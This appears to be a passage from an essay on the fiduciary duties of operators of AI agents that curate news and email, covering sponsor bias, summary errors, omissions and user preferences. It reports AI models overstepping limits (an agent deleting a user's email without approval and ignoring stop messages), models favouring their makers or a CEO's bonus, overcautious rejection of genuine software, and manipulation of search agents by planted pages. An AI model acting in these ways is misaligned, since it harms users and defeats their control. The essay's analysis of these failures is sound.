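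xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (total favouritism), DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. These averages are too small to detect in a single conversation. The newest models tested, which included Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were the least biased in their families, possibly because they had improved or because they detected the test. Finke and Casper can't say whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident or had nothing to do with it.

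*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether a model favours whoever it reports to. Each model advised a fictional company on whether to cut an investment. Some models reported to the chief executive, others to the board or an outside auditor. All had instructions to be objective, and information showing that a cut would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus.

When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. That gap fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the gap between the chief executive group and the board and auditor groups combined met it. Five models showed a clear response to the bonus when they reported to the chief executive: Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B. Gemini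 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. So and Imas ran these trials in April, when several of the models were already old.

A curating agent may also pick up paid content that its operator never sold. Agents often search and shop through outside tools, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, surveyed 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers in November and found evidence of ads on 0.57%. Of the 6,499 ads they collected, only 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label. They studied what the tools sent to agents and did not test what any model then passed on to its user.

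### Would the same thing happen with news?

Nearly all the evidence on sponsors concerns products. Finke and Casper's study used news articles, and answering its questions is similar to writing a two-line summary, but the models did not choose which stories to show.

No published experiment seems to have tested, even with pretend payments, whether a model sorting someone's news or email favours a publisher or sender that pays the model's operator. The closest test of ranking is *Polarization by Default* (2026), in which language models pick ten social media posts from a pool of 100. The researchers gave the models six instructions, such as to choose informative posts or those likely to get the most likes and comments, and compared the chosen posts with the whole pool. The instructions cover an operator that wants engagement, but none mentions a sponsor.

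The effect may be larger there. Most models recommended the sponsored flight even though it cost about twice as much. Two articles about school funding may be almost equally good, so a nudge towards the sponsor's could sway a model more easily. On the other hand, a curating agent has a written profile of what the teacher wants, and in Maier and colleagues' experiment, a definite rule from the user nearly eliminated the sponsor's advantage. "Everything from the school straight away" is that kind of rule, but "interesting local news" leaves much more to the model's judgement.

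### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange argues that a company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, which means keeping it from shaping decisions that affect users. If neither is possible, the company must stop the activity. Lange applies these steps to assistants designed to keep people engaged. The table extends them to each of the curator's conflicts.

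| Conflict | Eliminate | Neutralise | Cease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Charge users and take no ads | Keep ads outside the ten places and away from the ranking system | Stop selling ads in the briefing |
| Time spent | Earn the same however long people read | Keep reading time out of the ranking's goals and have outsiders check | Stop adjusting the ranking to users' behaviour |
| Publisher deals | Do without the deal | Pay a flat fee and hide the deal from the ranking system | End the deal |
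| The operator's own content and reputation | Sell the news service or network | Apply the same ranking rules to rivals, and use another company's model for stories about the operator | Leave the operator's service out unless the user asks for it |
| Owners' politics | Rarely possible, since owners have opinions | Stop owners from changing the agent's instructions, and publish every change | Stop selecting political news |

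Read literally, a rule that operators must eliminate any conflict they can would ban ads completely, because any operator could charge a subscription instead. But Lange does not think loyalty forbids profitable business, and OpenAI argues that ads pay for access for people who would not subscribe. A reasonable compromise is to offer every user a version without the conflict on tolerable terms, such as OpenAI's ad-free option with fewer messages.

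The conflict of interest is hardest to remove when the operator profits from the time users spend. A firm can pay a financial adviser a salary instead of a commission without changing the advice itself. This is harder with a commercial assistant because the company often trains or adjusts the system to increase engagement. Lange suggests separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs what users see, and recording why the company made each decision. But he doubts that current methods can fully separate the goal of increasing engagement from that of serving the user.

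Not every measurement creates a conflict. If the teacher marks an item as useful and the agent learns from it, the operator is doing what loyalty requires. General satisfaction scores are a poor guide to someone's interests, so relying on them is mainly a problem of care. It becomes a problem of loyalty when the operator knows that the scores mislead and leaves them uncorrected because fixing them would reduce use. Optimising for reading time that the operator can turn into money creates a conflict from the start.

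For advertising, the results on flights suggest that neutralising has to be built into the system. Telling a model about the operator's sponsors and then asking it to be fair failed badly with GPT-5.1. Withholding the sponsors' names from the ranking model is much safer. That would not remove a bias the model acquired in training, which is why the table's suggestion for news about the operator is to use another company's model.

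### Can disclosure cure a conflict the user cannot see?

Under Lange's steps, a company cannot keep a conflict of interest just by disclosing it. Agency law is more permissive, because a principal who knows the relevant facts can consent to the conflict. With a curating agent, the most relevant fact is usually what the user didn't see because someone paid to have something else shown.

An ad below a ChatGPT answer doesn't displace any of the answer, so a clear label gives the user most of what they need to know. In a briefing with ten places, every sponsored item takes a place that another item could have had. Suppose two of the teacher's ten items come from a newspaper group that pays the operator, and both are labelled. Both might have been included without the payment, or one might have replaced an email from the council about closing the teacher's road. The labels are the same in either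 case, so the teacher can't tell what, if anything, was left out because of the payment.

Labels don't help when a conflict of interest leads the operator to leave something out. If it omits a report about its own data breach, there is nothing on the page to label. A general warning that it may omit stories about itself would not tell the teacher which stories to look for.

Defenders of disclosure can point out that people who know about a conflict can act on it. The customers in Maier and colleagues' study needed only one extra sentence in their request to avoid the sponsored flight, and a teacher who knew about the newspaper deal could write a similar one. But the customers' request worked with two flights that were easy to compare. A table of 400 emails, posts and articles would take the teacher all morning to read, and it couldn't be sorted by price.

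Disclosure also has to reach the user. The label on a paid search result is text that the model reads and may leave out of its answer, as most models did with the airlines' sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard tag to each paid item, which the app would display whatever the model wrote. But they also cite earlier research in which people often failed to recognise ads in chatbot answers, even when the answers carried a disclosure.

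Operators have some reason to keep labels discreet. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgements on where an ad should go in a chatbot's answer. People tended to dislike the placements that made ads easiest to notice, and when an ad was labelled "sponsored", their preference shifted towards the end of the answer. An operator that labels ads honestly may therefore have to put them where fewer people look.

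A more useful disclosure would show what each payment changed. An operator that can rerun the ranking with a payment removed, as evidence for its defense in court, could also print the result under the paid article: "Without this payment, you would have seen the council's email about your road." The teacher could read that in seconds and decide whether a cheaper subscription was worth it. Most sponsors would dislike the notice, but an operator unwilling to print it would have good reason to doubt that its users had really agreed to the arrangement.

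This only works if the payment is a separate input to the ranking. If the operator has trained the model to maximise reading time, or the model has learned to treat its maker leniently, there is no neutral ranking to compare with. The operator can admit that the bias exists but can't say which items the teacher missed because of it, so the teacher can't give informed consent to it.

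## What counts as careful filtering when the user never sees what was left out?

The duty of care covers bad filtering even by an operator that refuses every outside payment. A curating agent may distort an item in its summary, leave out one that mattered, or be manipulated by content written to influence it. If it can also delete or send messages, it can do damage directly.

### Summaries that mislead

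In a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, defined as one that could materially mislead the user. It also reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

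DW (2025) reported that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, but they worked for the broadcasters whose stories were involved. Gemini also raised the average. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with below 25% for each of the other three assistants. The answers came from free versions in May and June 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

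Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures in July 2026, but other researchers have tested newer models. In February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly, but the questions were multiple choice. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Every model did worst in Hindi, often because it relied on an English source with different details. An operator that tests its agent only in English therefore knows little about how well it serves a Hindi speaker.

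More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or none, and only 3% came from misreading the right one. This is encouraging for email, because the agent already has the message it needs to summarise. The agent may do worse on the teacher's local politics, because the searches that found nothing useful were concentrated on local details and little-known people.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims in answers to 3,135 political questions from models available in May. GPT-5.5 made at least one false claim in 8.9% of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 41.1% and Grok 4.3 in 42.9%. The fact-checking system ran on GPT models, which may have favoured GPT-5.5, and human experts agreed only moderately on which claims were false.

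The rates are lower per claim, because a typical answer contained more than ten claims. On average, 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims were false, compared with 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Ten short summaries might contain 20 claims in total. If the same rates applied, the teacher's briefing would include at least one false claim on about one morning in six with GPT-5.5, and on more than half of mornings with Claude Opus 4.7. Summarising a text is probably easier than answering a political question, so the real figures may be lower.

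A summary can also mislead without a false statement. "The council will close your road in May" is a poor summary of an email saying that the council will close it if the budget passes. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tried to detect such gaps automatically in meeting summaries by changing a fact in the source and measuring how far the summary depended on it. After allowing for harmless differences in wording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Operators can't yet count on software to find these errors afterwards. A simpler precaution is to copy dates, amounts and conditions word for word from the original.

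### Content written to influence the agent

A curating agent constantly reads text written by people who want the user's attention. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested how easily such text sways agents that search the web. They gave 13 models 308 cases each, covering health, finance, law and consumer technology. In most cases they replaced up to three genuine search results with invented pages promoting a product or service, then checked whether the agent recommended it.

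The manipulation worked on Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4% of cases and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hidden commands rarely affected any model. Pages that resembled trustworthy evidence were much more effective, especially when several different sources appeared to agree. Repeating a single source made little difference.

An agent preparing a news briefing may be vulnerable to the same trick, because coverage by several outlets is a natural sign that a story matters. Email could be even easier to exploit, because anyone with the teacher's address can send a message. Getting invented pages into search results takes some effort, and Chen and colleagues assumed that this had already happened.

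Adding a warning about unreliable sources helped all three models tested, but it only cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate to 24.6%. Asking a model to check its own work is also a weak safeguard. When an attack on a technology question succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while an outside model rated them at 0.30.

An agent can also be too suspicious. In a small separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine OpenClaw software, or the option of adding a feature to it, in eight of ten cases with no attack. In a briefing, the same mistake would be an omission error. An operator that measures only how often outsiders fool its agent could improve its results by having the agent discard more of the teacher's mail.

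In every model family where Chen and colleagues tested both smaller and larger models, the smaller ones were more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues warn that users on cheaper plans can end up less safe if companies give them cheaper models without telling them. An operator that knows its free model is easy to manipulate should at least limit what that model can do, for example by not letting it recommend investments based on unsolicited email. A duty of care need not entitle every user to the most expensive model.

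### An instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her email without waiting for approval, says her instruction to wait had worked well on a small "toy" inbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). She says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens its record of the conversation to free up space, and the instruction was lost. Yue repeatedly messaged the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer where it was operating.

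Yue called this a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). A company selling the same product to schoolteachers would have a harder time using that excuse, because full inboxes are normal and a careful operator would test on them.

The design was also fragile because the limit on the agent's authority was a sentence the model had to retain. The email program could instead block every deletion until the user approves it. Deleted messages could stay recoverable for a month, and a stop button could cut off the agent's access without relying on the model. These precautions are ordinary software engineering, so a court could find an operator careless for omitting them without needing a theory of AI.

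### Fifteen missed items a year

Omissions are harder to judge because even a good filter misses some important items. Suppose the head teacher at the same school receives 500 items a day, of which the agent shows 40. On a typical day, 2 of the 500 matter, which adds up to about 730 a year. A filter that catches 98% of those still misses about 15 a year.

The head teacher checks 20 of the 460 discarded items every day, chosen at random. Each missed item then has a 1 in 23 chance of being checked. Over a year, the head teacher would look at 7,300 discarded items and find, on average, about 0.65 of the 15 missed items.

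If a year of random checks found no missed items, that would prove very little. A filter that caught only 91% of the important items, missing 67 instead of 15, would still have a 5% chance of getting through the year without the checks finding any of them. The head teacher therefore can't use spot checks to tell a very good filter from a mediocre one.

It is much better to start with the likeliest mistakes. The agent has already scored every item, so the head teacher could look at the 20 that came closest to being shown. The gain depends on how many of the missed items are in that group:

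| Daily check of 20 discarded items | Missed items found per year |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring discards, if they include a quarter of the misses | 3.7 |
| Highest-scoring discards, if they include half of the misses | 7.3 |
| Highest-scoring discards, if they include three quarters of the misses | 11.0 |

The method beats random checks as long as the top 20 contain more than about 4% of the misses, which should be easy for any working filter to achieve. An operator could build it into the product as a short list of subject lines headed "nearly included".

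However, this finds only mistakes about which the filter was uncertain. A letter from a pension provider may look so much like marketing that the filter ranks it near the bottom. To catch that, the operator needs a second check that does not miss the same things. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system of this kind for hospital records. It uses clinicians' past summaries to learn how likely they would be to include each sentence of a patient's record. It then takes the highest-scoring sentences, up to a chosen limit, and checks which ones the AI's summary left out. A higher limit finds more omissions but gives reviewers more to check. For email, a second model could learn from the messages the head teacher used to answer or star before the agent took over.

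Operators can also test filters on artificial inboxes where the right answers are known. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses six inboxes of 20 messages each, with a correct action for every message, to measure whether agents bury chosen topics such as billing complaints. *EmailBench* (2026) has 206 scenarios for email agents, some of which involve sorting an inbox. Such tests can reveal serious faults, but a small inbox would not have triggered the failure that Yue experienced. Measuring a low miss rate also requires many important messages. If a test had only 50, a filter that catches 98% of important messages would miss one on average, but by chance it could miss none or several.

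All of this arithmetic assumes that the item reached the agent, which is fair for an inbox but not for news. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on very different sources for the same questions. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. A briefing may therefore lack a story that the agent never received, and no review of what the agent discarded would find it. The operator could tell users which major sources its agent can't read.

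### How good should the agent be?

Agency law compares an agent's conduct with what is normal for agents in similar circumstances, and Warner's bill refers to an "ordinarily prudent person". Both suggest comparing a curating agent with a human assistant. That comparison is hard to apply because few people have an assistant who reads 500 items a day, which would take almost three hours at 20 seconds each.

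Comparing the agent to a competent human assistant works best for errors that no such assistant would make, such as deleting messages after being told to wait, or treating a letter from a court as an advertisement. The comparison is too lenient in other respects. A human assistant might be forgiven for missing one item when tired, but software does not get tired, and one fault in it can affect every user at once.

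Courts could instead hold the agent to the standard of the best available filter. This would push operators to improve, but almost all of them would count as careless by definition, and "best" is hard to define. In Wilde and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 made the fewest false claims, while Claude Opus 4.7 cited the best sources. A model that leads one month may be out of date a few months later.

The standard of care should still take account of better available technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered the loss of barges in a storm after the tugs towing them, which had no working radio receivers, missed the weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By this reasoning, an operator whose filter keeps no list of near misses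 could not defend it just by showing that its competitors keep no such list either.

The third comparison is with what the user would have noticed alone. If the head teacher used to skim 500 items and catch 90% of the important ones, they were missing 73 a year, far more than the agent's 15. Someone who caught 99% would miss more with the agent, but might accept that to save hours of reading.

An agent that misses an important item can do more harm than a user who misses it. People who skim their own mail know they have skimmed it and may go back if they feel uneasy, while those who rely on an agent tend to stop looking. The EBU and BBC report cites a survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Suzgun and colleagues similarly argue that a system that fails 5% of the time invites more reliance than one that fails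 30% of the time.

A sensible minimum standard is that an agent should miss no more than its typical user would have missed reading unaided. If it misses more, the operator should have to warn people or stop offering the product for that purpose. If the agent meets the minimum, courts could still judge how carefully the operator chose, tested and monitored the filter, as they do when they review a trustee's prudence. They could compare the agent with a human reader to identify glaring mistakes, and with better filters on the market to see which precautions were practical.

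### Each item or the whole selection?

Trust law has dealt with a similar problem in judging investments. American courts traditionally looked at each investment on its own, so a trustee could be liable for one bad purchase even if the rest of the portfolio had done well. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, courts must instead judge each decision in the context of the whole portfolio and an overall strategy suited to the trust. A risky share may therefore be sensible for a trust that holds mostly safe bonds.

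This approach suits news and social feeds. If the briefing omits one article about a bus strike but includes another, the teacher loses very little. A few dull choices are also acceptable for the sake of a varied selection. Judging every article separately would encourage operators to include anything a user might later complain about missing, and the briefing would soon be as long as the feeds it replaced.

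Judging the agent's selections as a whole suits email much less well. A gain on one share can make up for a loss on another because both are money, but forty well-chosen articles can't make up for a missed pension deadline or hospital appointment. For messages like these, a court should look at the individual item. Whether a notice that the agent filtered out still has legal effect is a separate question.

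When a filter wrongly hides a message, whether the operator has breached its duty depends on whether it took reasonable precautions for that kind of message. The miss alone is not a breach, just as a bad investment alone is not.

A good overall average doesn't show that the filtering was careful, because the misses may be concentrated among the most serious messages. Suppose 700 of the head teacher's 730 important items are routine school messages and 30 are legal or financial letters. If the filter misses 7 of the school messages and 8 of the letters, it catches 98% of the important items but loses more than a quarter of the letters. The prudent investor rule would not excuse this, because it generally requires trustees to diversify so that losses are not concentrated in one place. A careful operator would measure misses separately for each kind of message and set the filter to discard far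 fewer of the serious ones, even if the head teacher then had to read a few more bank advertisements.

The user's instructions can help decide which test applies. If the teacher asks for "local politics once a week", a reasonable selection is enough, and the teacher can hardly complain that one council story is missing. But "everything from the school straight away" applies to every message, so filtering well over the week as a whole doesn't excuse losing one.

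## Should the agent serve what users ask for, what they click on, or what they would endorse on reflection?

A user's instructions help determine how careful an agent has to be, but people often ask for one thing and click on another. Suppose the schoolteacher adds "less outrage" to the preference profile. A week later, the council proposes merging the teacher's school with one across town, and local social media fills with furious posts. The teacher opens most of them, some after midnight, and skips the council's own report. After time to reflect, the teacher would say they want to know what the council is proposing, when it will vote, and why some parents are so angry.

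The teacher's request for "less outrage" is a stated preference. The midnight clicks on furious posts suggest a revealed preference for them. The Sunday answer is closer to a reflective preference, which is what someone would choose with adequate information, real alternatives and enough self-control. Lazar and colleagues call these "considered preferences" and think behaviour is an unreliable guide to them, because people often lack those conditions when they scroll through a feed.

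An agent could prepare three very different briefings about the merger:

| The agent follows | What the briefing contains | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The stated preference, read literally | Nothing, because nearly every post about the merger is angry | The teacher misses the vote |
| The revealed preference | Six furious posts | The teacher reads them all and regrets it |
| The reflective preference | The plan, the date of the vote and the best argument from each side | The agent has to guess what the teacher would say on a quiet Sunday |

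### A reader with two selves

Clicks can mislead even an operator that only wants its users to be happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such an operator to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of a user, who looks at items one at a time. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. While still interested, the deliberate self gets an average value *v* from each item but gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further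 items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

On average, the deliberate self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items, and the impulsive self adds another *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives:

- Items read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app at all.

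Suppose *v* is 1.6, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The deliberate self then wants ten items and gains 0.6 from each, for a total of 6. The table shows what happens as the operator makes the feed harder to put down but no more valuable.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Items read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (19 if the user opened the app) | 0 (−3 if the user opened the app) |

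An operator that sees only how many items people read would count each step down to the fourth row as an improvement, and couldn't explain why the user then quit. It also couldn't tell whether sessions were long for a good reason or a bad one. If better articles kept the deliberate self interested for 14 items without any hooks, the user would read as much as in the fourth row but gain 8.4 instead of 2.

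Engaging content, such as lively writing, can hold the impulsive self's attention and also be worth more to the deliberate self. If *v* rises with *p*, from 1.6 when *p* is zero to 1.8 when *p* is 0.5, the net benefit rises from 6 to 7. But if *v* keeps rising at that rate, the net benefit falls to 5.2 when *p* reaches 0.8, even though the user is reading more.

The model contains no advertisers. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider who re-ranked a feed using only people's activity would make the same mistake. So even a subscription operator with no conflict of interest can serve its users badly by learning from their clicks. Limiting a briefing to ten items at least gives it an end, but all ten could still be items that attract clicks without serving the user.

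Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. That is plausible for eating crisps, but their model can't prove it, and it needs a defence for politics.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

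Twitter's ranking picked tweets that were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets typically vary). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranking also picked more partisan tweets and more tweets that expressed hostility to political opponents, both by 0.24. After reading these tweets, people felt worse about the other side.

Overall, participants liked Twitter's picks very slightly more than recent tweets (by 0.06), but they liked its political picks less than recent political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer, so for politics, use rose while stated satisfaction fell, as in the two-selves model.

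Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed had fewer insults aimed at the reader's own side but about as many aimed at the other side. An agent that learned from the teacher's ratings could similarly interpret "less outrage" as less outrage from parents the teacher disagrees with.

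The researchers partly fixed this by breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. That greatly reduced the hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side than the other feeds did.

These results come from only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter had chosen half of them for engagement, so civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. Each yes-or-no answer about a tweet is also a stated preference, which people may have given without much thought.

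For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. Each participant designed a news feed for an imaginary person, and these feeds were more satisfying and drew on more reliable sources than a feed built for engagement. Kim and colleagues used an imaginary reader so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. But people may choose higher-quality news for a stranger than they would read themselves.

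### Steering a feed in plain language

Some platforms already take requests in plain language. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes a tool that lets people write a post telling Threads what they want to see more or less of. According to Social Media Today, each request lasts three days, and users can view active requests and cancel them early. The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) describes an app that builds a whole feed from a conversation.

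Operators still decide what people may ask for. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that when Instagram extended similar controls to its main feed in June, users couldn't ask for more posts from the accounts they followed. An agent with a duty to obey would have to honour that fairly basic request.

A harder problem is that people don't know what to write when asked to describe the feed they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues call this the "articulation gap" in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). They asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed. Half then answered a language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what made a post useful or annoying. The other half revised their descriptions alone, with similar written advice. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview to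 one built from their first description, 29% preferred the earlier feed and 23% were neutral. People who had revised alone split almost evenly.

An interviewer would probably have asked the teacher whether "less outrage" covers an angry post that contains real news. But several participants in *Bonsai* (2025), a study of a similar tool, found it hard to put their interests into words and wanted to give examples of posts instead.

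People also forget to update what they wrote. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested this with 15 users of YouTube Shorts over ten days. Software asked one group brief questions while they scrolled, such as whether they wanted more videos like the current one. The other group could change their preferences at any time but had to remember to do it. The first group averaged 11.5 changes per person and the second averaged 0.14. A law that only required operators to provide a settings page would therefore probably achieve very little.

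Users in the first group wanted to see 49.3% of the videos, compared with 20.3% in the second. The difference came less from the questions than from the software, which steered YouTube automatically for the first group by imitating viewing habits that matched each person's preferences. The second group had to start that process themselves and rarely did.

### What an instruction means in law

Under section 2.02 of the agency Restatement, an agent's authority depends on how it reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives, given the context and its fiduciary duty, so it doesn't have to take the words literally. The teacher who wrote "less outrage" had also written "everything from the school straight away", and any sensible assistant would understand that the teacher still wanted to hear about the school closing. The duty to obey applies to the instruction as interpreted in this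 way.

Conduct can also convey an instruction. A user who gives a post a thumbs-down means the agent to act on it, but one who lingers over a furious post isn't trying to tell the agent anything. If someone asks an assistant to stop ordering cakes for the office and then eats three at a colleague's birthday, the assistant shouldn't order more cakes, but could reasonably ask whether the instruction still stands.

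Trust law offers a way to favour the calmer self. A settlor can set terms that the beneficiary later dislikes, and American courts usually enforce them. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a father had left his son money in instalments, with the last due at 30. The son asked for all of it in his early twenties, and the Massachusetts court refused. English law is less protective, because *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) lets an adult who is the only person entitled to the money demand it early.

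The American rule in *Claflin* protects a father's wishes about his own money, so it is a poor reason to hold the teacher to last Sunday's opinions. Even if we treat the Sunday teacher as the settlor and the midnight teacher as the beneficiary, they are the same adult, and most American states let people who create a revocable trust for themselves change its terms whenever they like.

Guardianship law is the most direct precedent for guessing what someone would want. A guardian using substituted judgement makes the decision the person would have made if able, while one applying a best-interests test decides what would be best for them. Substituted judgement is the default under the American model statute of 2017, unless it would cause unreasonable harm. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes, beliefs and values.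 These rules would suit an agent that sorts mail for a parent with advanced dementia.

But they apply only to people who can't decide for themselves. Under the English act, making an unwise decision doesn't show a lack of capacity. Courts let others guess at an adult's wishes when nobody can ask the adult, but the agent can ask the teacher.

People sometimes want to limit their own later choices. A teacher who knows about their midnight scrolling might tell the agent to block politics after nine in the evening and ignore any later request to lift the block. This resembles the self-exclusion schemes that bookmakers offer to gamblers. In *Calvert v William Hill*, an English case of 2008, a gambler had asked for a six-month ban from telephone betting, and the bookmaker failed to impose it. The trial judge held that the bookmaker had taken on a duty to exclude him. The gambler still lost, both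 at trial and in the Court of Appeal, because he would have ruined himself by betting elsewhere.

A permanent lock would conflict with the principal's right to withdraw an agent's authority at any time. A delay is easier to justify. If the teacher cancelled the block at midnight, the change would take effect at eight the next morning. A determined teacher could still open the app and read the originals, so the delay would make acting on impulse harder but not impossible.

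### The case for reflective preferences

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the desires people have from the desires they want to have. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the distinction to social media feeds. In one important sense, people live authentically when they act on desires they endorse, but not when they keep giving in to a desire they reject, even if they give in every day. A recommender that learns from clicks strengthens desires that its users may be trying to resist. On this view, "less outrage" deserves more weight than the midnight clicks because it expresses what the teacher wants to want.

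Endorsing a desire doesn't make it well informed. The teacher might wholeheartedly endorse ignoring local politics without knowing about the merger. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) adds the condition that the desire be informed. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts would want him to drink clear fluids, and Railton holds that this is what is good for him.

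The relevant question is what an informed Lonnie would want the real, uninformed Lonnie to read, not what the informed Lonnie would read. The distinction matters for news because a teacher who already knew everything about the merger would have no use for a briefing.

### Whose reflection?

Philosophers have doubted that a fully informed version of a person could judge what is good for that person. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that to compare all the lives a person could lead, the informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what some lives are like comes from never having known any other, and someone who remembers the alternatives can't experience that. If the informed self experienced the lives one after another, its verdict might also depend on the order.

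Connie Rosati raised a related worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Taking in so much information would change someone's personality, and they might become a stranger whose advice the actual person has no reason to accept. A teacher who had vividly experienced every side of every local dispute might become deeply compassionate or cynical, and could recommend quite different reading depending on which.

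A user may not have a settled preference for the agent to find. Brown notes that, according to psychologists, people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them. His example is a lawyer who realises that she wants to be a painter after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law.

For curation, the risk that operators will abuse this standard is a bigger problem than the philosophical puzzle. An operator could fill the teacher's briefing with its own favourite causes, or its own magazine, and claim that the teacher would approve after enough thought. The teacher could not disprove this, because the claim is about an imaginary version of themselves. Goodman's worry that a mistaken guess is hard to tell from self-dealing becomes much more serious if the operator is also allowed to discount what the user actually says.

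These objections are strongest against requiring complete information and weaker against ordinary corrections. If the teacher muted "Hillside" thinking it was a property company's newsletter, when it was actually the name of the merger consultation, the agent can point this out without a theory of well-being. Barua and colleagues also use "reflective preferences" more modestly, for views people form as they actually think about their feeds. A real person holds these views at a particular time. They may be badly informed, but the user can revise them, and an operator can't simply make them up.

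### A user who wants only agreeable news

Suppose the teacher tells the agent to leave out anything that supports the merger. The agent should first check what the teacher means, because the teacher may be tired of insults but not mind opposing arguments. If the teacher really wants one side, the agent should comply, since people have always been free to buy only newspapers they agree with. Lazar and colleagues think that fears of agents creating "filter bubbles" are probably exaggerated, since most people who can already shut out opposing views choose not to. The results from Twitter make this a little less reassuring, because people there mostly reduced partisanship by dropping their opponents.

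An agent that shows only one side's articles must still report the facts accurately. If a poll finds that 60% of parents support the merger, the agent may leave it out as instructed, but it must not tell a teacher who asks how the campaign is going that parents oppose the plan. The agent should also occasionally mention that the filter is on, because someone who set it in March may have forgotten by June and think that the merger has no supporters. There may be civic reasons to show the teacher both sides, but those concern the agent's duties to other people.

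### A request to hide medical results

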